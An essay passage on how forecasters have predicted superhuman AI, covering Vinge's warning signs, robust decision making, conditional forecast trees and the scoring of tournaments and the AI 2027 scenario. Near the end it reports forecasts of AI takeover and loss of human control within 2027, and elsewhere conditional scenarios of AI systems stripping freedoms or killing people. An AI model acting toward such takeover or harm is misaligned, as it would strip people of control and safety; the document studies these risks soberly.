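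In the 1998 debate, he had already suggested how people might tell which way the world was heading. One sign of approaching superhuman intelligence would be lasting technological unemployment, in which workers who lost their jobs to machines could not find new ones in other industries. Another would be that the best research organisations no longer ran short of scientists. He also expected the most powerful computer systems to become less like engineered machines and more like animals, with behaviour their makers couldn't fully predict. Today's neural networks fit that description well, which counts in his favour, but he gave no probability or date that would let others score the prediction.

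A symptom is useful only if it is much more likely in one future than in the other. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that superhuman intelligence is coming, and that lasting unemployment has an 80% chance of appearing if it is and a 20% chance if it isn't. Seeing lasting unemployment should raise their probability that superhuman intelligence is coming from 50% to 80%. But if a long recession could easily cause the same unemployment, so that the 20% should be 60%, their probability should rise only to 57% (0.8/1.4). Vinge made this point about failed software projects, which he expected in either future.

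In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge admitted that scenarios don't cover every surprise, but hoped they would leave people more flexible than relying entirely on one vision of the future. In 2007 he suggested that planning more than fifty years ahead made practical sense only if the Singularity didn't happen. In 1998, however, he had said that if superhuman minds arrived gradually, speculating about them was a matter of life and death.

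### Choosing the policy with the least regret

Planners who have a set of scenarios still need a way to choose a policy. Lempert and Popper began work on this problem at RAND in the early 1990s, while studying climate change and Eastern Europe's move to market economies. With Steven Bankes, a RAND computer scientist, they developed robust decision making, a method for finding a policy that does reasonably well in many futures instead of the best policy for one. It is meant for cases where people can't agree on how the world works, how likely each outcome is, or which outcomes are good.

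The method measures a policy's regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best policy for that future. In an invented example, a coastal town can build no sea wall, a low one or a high one. The table gives the total cost of building and flood damage in millions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | Sea rises a little | Sea rises moderately | Sea rises a lot | Largest regret |
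|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 (0) | 100 (70) | 300 (240) | 240 |
| Low wall | 20 (20) | 30 (0) | 100 (40) | 40 |
| High wall | 60 (60) | 60 (30) | 60 (0) | 60 |

A town that chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret will build the low wall, even if its residents disagree about how far the sea will rise.

But ignoring the probabilities can be a mistake. If a small rise has a 90% chance and the other two futures have 5% each, building no wall costs $20 million on average, compared with $24.5 million for the low wall. The rule can also change its answer when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose an insurer offers a policy that costs the town $100 million in the first two futures but pays out after a large rise, leaving a net cost of $20 million. The largest regret is then $80 million for the low wall, $60 million for the high wall and $100 million for the insurance,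 so the rule now selects the high wall.

For this reason, Lempert and colleagues don't simply apply the rule and stop. In their main example, a computer model followed population, income and pollution in rich and poor countries through the twenty-first century. They tested policies in these steps:

1. People list the possible policies, the uncertain facts and several ways to judge the outcome.
2. The computer works out each policy's regret in a large number of futures.
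3. It searches for futures in which the most promising policy does badly.
4. People decide whether those futures are plausible, change the policy if necessary, and repeat the test.

The team tested sixteen fixed policies that sped up the yearly fall in pollution per unit of output by different amounts, and all of them failed badly in many futures. One of them, a modest speed-up, had done well in all three scenarios that the team borrowed from an international group of scholars. A planner who relied on those scenarios would have thought the policy safe, but it failed disastrously under slightly different assumptions.

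The team then tried a policy that set pollution targets and adjusted its measures every year to meet them. A computer search turned up a future in which cleaner production cost poor countries about ten times as much as in the past, and the effort to meet the targets wrecked their economies. So the team added a rule that relaxed the targets if the annual cost exceeded 1% of output. That policy did much better. It still failed in a future where pollution caused repeated epidemics and officials cared nothing about public health, but planners who adopted it would know they were taking that risk.

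The study demonstrated the method on a simple model and made no policy recommendations. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the approach as stress-testing strategies rather than making better predictions. Water managers in the Colorado River basin have since used it, but that doesn't prove it improved their decisions.

The method also has a particular weakness where superhuman minds are concerned. Lempert and colleagues write that it is most vulnerable when its set of futures isn't diverse enough. They asked people to invent surprises and added these to the model, but this can't cover futures that no one is able to describe.

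### From distant scenarios to near questions

Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with scored forecasts in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Planners would first write scenarios, then work backwards from each one to near-term events that would suggest it was approaching. Forecasters would give probabilities for those events, and planners would revise their strategy as the forecasts changed and as they learned whether the events had happened. This should help with the weaknesses of both methods, because scenario writers rarely have their accuracy tested, and accurate forecasters often answer questions that don't matter much.

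Choosing the questions is the hard part. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a way to do it for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Conditional Trees* (2024). They interviewed 21 experts on AI and related dangers, and three highly skilled forecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewees estimated the chance that AI would reduce the world's population below 5,000 before 2100, and named earlier events that would change their estimate.

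The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions, which Vinge's symptoms lacked. The answer to one question, about AI systems taking away people's freedoms, is "yes" if, by 2030, such systems freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how much each would change their forecast of extinction. The parts have to fit together. If *U* is the distant event and *C* the near one, then

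P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* if *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* if not *C*)

In one of the resulting trees, the average forecast of extinction from AI was 0.94%. It would rise to 6.21% if two conditions were met. The first was that by 2030, experts believed a pathogen able to cause human extinction would soon be feasible at fairly low cost. The second was that by 2050, AI systems had killed more than a million people without anyone intending it, and experts thought the world's response had done nothing noticeable to prevent a repeat.

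The forecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both events would happen. That case contributes 0.0282 × 6.21%, or about 0.18 percentage points, to the total forecast. The other 0.76 points come from the remaining 97.18% of cases, so the forecast would fall only to about 0.79% if the two events didn't both happen. Seeing both events would therefore be a good warning sign, but not seeing both would reassure planners only a little.

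McCaslin and colleagues therefore rated each question by how much its possible answers would change a forecast, weighted by how likely each answer was. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. The result was statistically significant, but it came from only eight people, and some averages depended heavily on one of them. That person gave a 0.5% chance of a "yes" to the question about lost freedoms and said that a "yes" would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. By these estimates, half of their original 0.1% probability of extinction (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%) came from futures in which that event happened.

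People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If nobody had built a safe AI system with human-level abilities by 2070, experts worried about AI would on average raise their estimated probability of extinction by half, while the more sceptical superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters assumed nobody had built such a system at all, safe or unsafe. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that sceptics generally found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive but would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities. As *All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* points out, people often disagree because they see the world differently, in which case a shared list of warning signs may not lead them to agree.

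The study measured how people expected to change their minds, which may differ from how they will change them. Between the first survey and a later one, two of the seven superforecasters who answered both roughly quadrupled their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the best questions to the public, and the answers due in 2030 will allow a first check. Even if people update as they expected, that won't show the events were reliable signs of extinction.

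### What to prepare before a transition

Planners who wait for warning signs may not have enough time to respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If the last century had happened ten times as fast, they note, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had needed to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

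MacAskill and Moorhouse give two reasons to work on other problems now, although many people who expect superintelligence think the only urgent task is to make it safe so that it can solve everything else. First, some dangers, such as new weapons, may arrive before a safe superintelligence does. Second, some solutions are possible only in advance. For example, countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead, but the eventual leader would have much less reason to agree.

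They therefore recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, building AI tools for negotiation and advice, and starting work on laws about digital minds and property in space. By the same reasoning, a problem can wait if nobody needs the answer before good AI advice is available and the delay doesn't close off any options. Designing a future vaccine can probably wait, but setting rules about who may use AI to make pathogens cannot.

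MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for urgency depends on how fast research would speed up. They estimate that the cost of running an AI system of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run such systems grows 2.5-fold, so AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year. If it began level with human effort, which grows about 4% a year, combined effort would be 13 times as large after one year. Discoveries would increase by less than that if researchers had to wait for experiments, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be less explosive in fields such as drug development.

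In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly however good the technology is. If they are right, institutions will have time to learn from their mistakes, and governments should strengthen their general ability to cope with shocks. Yudkowsky objects that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, in which case laws about property in space would make no difference.

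Rules written early may also miss questions that later matter. In 1967, two years before anyone landed on the Moon, the Outer Space Treaty banned countries from claiming territory there. That was a good time to agree, because no country yet had a claim to defend. But the treaty leaves unclear whether a company may own what it mines, and governments still disagree.

A government that can't decide between these views could compare how much it would regret each preparation under each view. Teaching officials how AI systems work costs little and would be useful whether change is fast or slow. Moving data centres to other countries is expensive, and most of the money would be wasted if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

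## How have forecasts about AI fared as systems approached human level?

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years, and people can keep repeating a forecast of "within thirty years" without ever setting a fixed deadline. Nobody built such a mind before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

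Vinge based his dates mainly on computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop, most participants accepted an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge thought the software would probably take longer, with many false starts. By that reasoning, his range should have ended later than Moravec's, but it ends two years earlier, in 2030.

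Since then, people have forecast what AI systems will be able to do, when they will match humans, and what will happen afterwards. They have done best at forecasting what the systems will be able to do.

### Fifteen to twenty-five years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when somebody would build AI. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years ahead. Vinge's forecast fits this pattern, since the middle of his window was about 24 years away when he wrote.

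Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also reported that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. The second finding was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to errors in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The study is therefore not evidence that experts predict AI no better than non-experts, though the correction doesn't show that experts predict it well. Separately, MIRI, the institute that published Yudkowsky's account of the three schools, complained that most surveys of experts had badly biased samples.

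A sensible forecaster could keep giving a date twenty years away. Suppose the chance of success is 3.4% every year. The chance of success within twenty years is then even (0.966^20 = 0.50), and if ten years pass without success, the chance within the next twenty is still even. But a long run of failures should lower the forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance, as it does in Davidson's formula.

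Some famous claims about AI can't be scored. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five famous claims. One came from the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, who expected a small group to make a significant advance in a single summer. That forecast had a deadline, and it failed. Another was the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that running a program isn't enough for understanding. It can't be scored because it has no deadline, and Searle could have gone on defending it however capable machines became.

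### A gold medal at 2.3%

The 2022 tournament that produced the extinction forecasts Narayanan and Kapoor criticised also asked about the near future. Its 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the organisers scored the 38 questions whose answers were known by then. Four of these concerned how well AI systems would do on particular tests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

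| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, which result in Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84 respectively. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

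If the four questions had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes occurring, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the questions were closely related, because anyone who underestimated the general speed of AI progress would be wrong on all of them. So the four misses are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones.

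The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts in each field expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so their forecasts were closer for AI and further off for clean energy. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

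Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

### Tests, revenue and public opinion in 2025

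The 421 people who answered a survey of forecasts for 2025 by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, expected much faster progress. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports their results. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time the survey opened, so where o3 changed the starting figures, the table uses the later ones.

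| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
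| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On all five tests, the median forecast was closer to the result than a forecast of no change would have been, though only slightly for SWE-bench Verified. On public opinion, the median forecast was about eight times as far off as a forecast of no change. Some respondents had expected job losses and safety fears to alarm people much more than they did.

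The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an old figure for OpenAI. The correct combined revenue for the three companies was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, which is still too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. They gave only a 30% chance for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but OpenAI raised that rating too. Nobody could score the question about persuasion because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

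These forecasters knew a lot about AI, but they predicted test scores better than effects on the economy and public opinion. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because they lacked good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. Only two questions were about effects, which is too few to show how large the difference is. Arb found the same difference in the predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein.

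### Three hours and six minutes

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a standing panel of AI researchers, economists, industry leaders and skilled forecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked panelists about time horizons, a measure of progress used by METR, which tests AI systems. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that it completes 80% of the time. The longest on record at the time was 1.5 hours.

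*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

The panelists were partly wrong about the present. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, says Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February. So Mythos Preview, which almost reached the panelists' forecast for December, already existed when they made that forecast, but METR hadn't published a measurement of it. A forecaster who relies on public records can be months behind what companies already have.

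The experts also seem to have expected a sharp slowdown. Their forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December meant doubling about every seven months. But their median year for reaching eight hours, only 1.2 doublings beyond 3.4, was 2030, which implies that the next doubling would take more than two years. The superforecasters' median was 2028, so they expected a milder slowdown. Medians from separate questions needn't fit together exactly, but a gap this large suggests that many experts doubted the trend would last.

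A much simpler forecast, which extended the recent trend in a straight line, would have done well. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best systems have gained about 15 points a year since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Extending the line by 13 months gives 166, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. But Epoch AI also found that the top scores rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so a forecast that extended the earlier line would now be about 17 points too low. The index also doesn't show how a system that scored 180 would affect the economy.

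Other forecasters were also too cautious in 2026. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), one forecaster reports that by early March her January forecast of time horizons looked clearly too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts over 18 months and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what those leaders expect in six months happens in six to eighteen. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, something they expect in two years would take between two and six, but 18 months of evidence can't show that it does.

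### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI systems might take over programming around the start of 2027 and lead to superintelligence by the end of that year. Unlike most scenarios, it includes many numbers that people can check.

The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) by calculating how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario. For example, it had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The score reached 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Averaged by category, actual progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace.

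The results depend on the choice of average and comparison. A plain average of all fifteen predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. The writers' published graph of time horizons contained an error. Measured progress was 66% as fast as the line on that graph, but 104% as fast as a central forecast from the model they had been using.

In August 2026 they graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70% to 90%, with 75% as a working figure. They had removed old questions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which may explain some of the improvement.

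Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, rather than 75%, makes the dates several months later. The scenario put the automation of programming about 21 months after publication. That would take 32 months at 65% of the pace (21/0.65), until December 2027, and 28 months at 75%, until August 2027.

The writers judged most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 to be accurate, but some were easy to get right. They admit that a passage on how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen. They had also expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects and give priority to acquiring computing power by mid-2026, but as far as they know it hasn't. They were roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American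 ones. Their misses, like those in the 2025 survey, were mostly about how people and governments would respond.

Kurzweil graded himself generously, which is a reason to be wary of forecasters who score their own predictions. The AI Futures Project also graded itself, but it published its calculations and pointed out its own mistakes. A bigger limitation is that all the graded predictions cover the years before machines take over research, so they can't test the scenario's most important claim, that progress would then speed up enormously.

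### Dates that move both ways

Forecasts of when AI will reach human level depend heavily on how the milestone is defined and how the question is worded. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and their combined forecast gave an even chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. AI Impacts asked other respondents to the same survey when machines could fully take over every occupation, and their answer was 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same achievement.

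The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in AI Impacts' survey of the year before. On Metaculus, the date by which forecasters gave general AI a 50% chance later moved the other way, from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to 2033 in February 2026. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* gives the February figures as a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, and a two-year shift is small compared with that spread. The researchers had started from a much later date, so the two groups' forecasts could move closer together while changing in opposite directions.

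The Forecasting Research Institute's panel counted a system as general AI only if it outperformed nine out of ten professionals, at no more than five times their cost, in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Without the assumption that it happens this century, the year by which the experts would give it a 50% chance lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

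That question asks people to predict other people's opinions, which can cause confusion. Someone who is certain that exactly 30% of panelists will agree would give an expected share of 30% but a zero probability of a majority. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction because of a problem with this kind of question, and titotal has explained the error in full.

The panel's dates suggest that Vinge's window will probably end too early. The median expert gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, assuming it happens this century. Multiplying that by the 80% chance that it does gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, and the chance by 2030 must be lower. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think Vinge will probably be right.

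Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*, have changed their forecasts a lot. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that they moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

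By August 2026 the project could estimate that date by extrapolating time horizons, revenue, or how much AI speeds up programming. Its forecasters preferred the third method. In a simplified version of it, the speed-up minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The speed-up minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the coder would arrive in spring 2028.

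The forecast date depends heavily on the starting speed-up, which nobody knows well. METR had measured speed-ups between 1.04 and 1.2 in an experiment, but thought these figures were too low because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated a speed-up of about 4 in an internal survey. If it was 1.2, the quantity has to grow from 0.2 to 19, and the date becomes a year later, in spring 2029.

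All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The methods may have agreed partly because the same people chose the inputs for all three. Those people acknowledged that they could have been biased towards confirming their existing views, although they had mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

Three months later, they changed their forecasts substantially. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies on a multiplicative scale, AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8).

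Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the effect of AI on research had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. The term means that a company would rather rely on such systems alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. At the beginning of the year, Lifland's median forecast for when programming would be automated, an easier milestone, had been the early 2030s.

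Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something important, even if the revision is large. But a reader who trusted the August forecast because three methods agreed would have been too confident. The revision also depends mostly on one organisation's estimate for one company, and the lower end of METR's range would imply much less acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks earlier dates are right but some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%".

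### Do forecasters disagree more about what comes after?

If Vinge was right, forecasters should agree reasonably well about what happens before the threshold and much less about what happens after it. They don't agree well about when the threshold will arrive, with one forecast giving 2027 and the other 2050, but some of that gap comes from different definitions and from six months of news between the two forecasts.

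Experts and superforecasters largely agree on the size of AI's effects. The 2026 panel used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which ranks technologies from 1 to 10 by how much they change society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average probabilities for AI's effect by 2040 were 35% for level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. The superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

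But two groups can agree on average and still know very little. The experts put the remaining 30% on level 7 or below, so they thought AI was almost as likely to matter no more than credit cards as to matter at least as much as farming. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across the panel's questions, about half the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

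People also disagree about whether the effects will be good. About 70% of superforecasters expected AI to benefit the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed more about human extinction than about test scores. Odds measure this disagreement better than percentages, since a gap of two points means far more at 1% than at 50%. The experts' odds for the four test results were 2.7 to 4.3 times the superforecasters' odds. For extinction from AI by 2100, they were about 8 times as high, with medians of 3% and 0.38%. This supports Vinge only weakly, because people also disagree more about distant or rare events that don't involve superhuman minds.

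A smaller study by the Forecasting Research Institute found a much wider gap. The group worried about AI gave a 20% chance of it causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The organisers chose the 22 participants because they already disagreed about AI risk, so the gap doesn't show how far apart forecasters usually are.

In the 2022 tournament, people had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side substantially changed the other's views. The organisers also couldn't tell from the scored questions which side to trust, because accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. Similarly, in the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well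 on the 2025 questions as people who expected them later.

So a good short-term record doesn't yet show which forecasters are right about the longer term. The same caution applies to AI systems that make forecasts, which Astral Codex Ten describes as still unproven on conditional questions.

Some recent forecasts of consequences have much nearer deadlines. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress soon, "with potential takeover by AIs within 6-12 months". Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely but realistic that humanity could lose control of its future during 2027. Neither forecast, as Mowshowitz states it, includes a probability, so nobody will be able to mark either one wrong if the event doesn't happen. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is easier to score, but only if companies and governments don't deliberately slow the work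 down.
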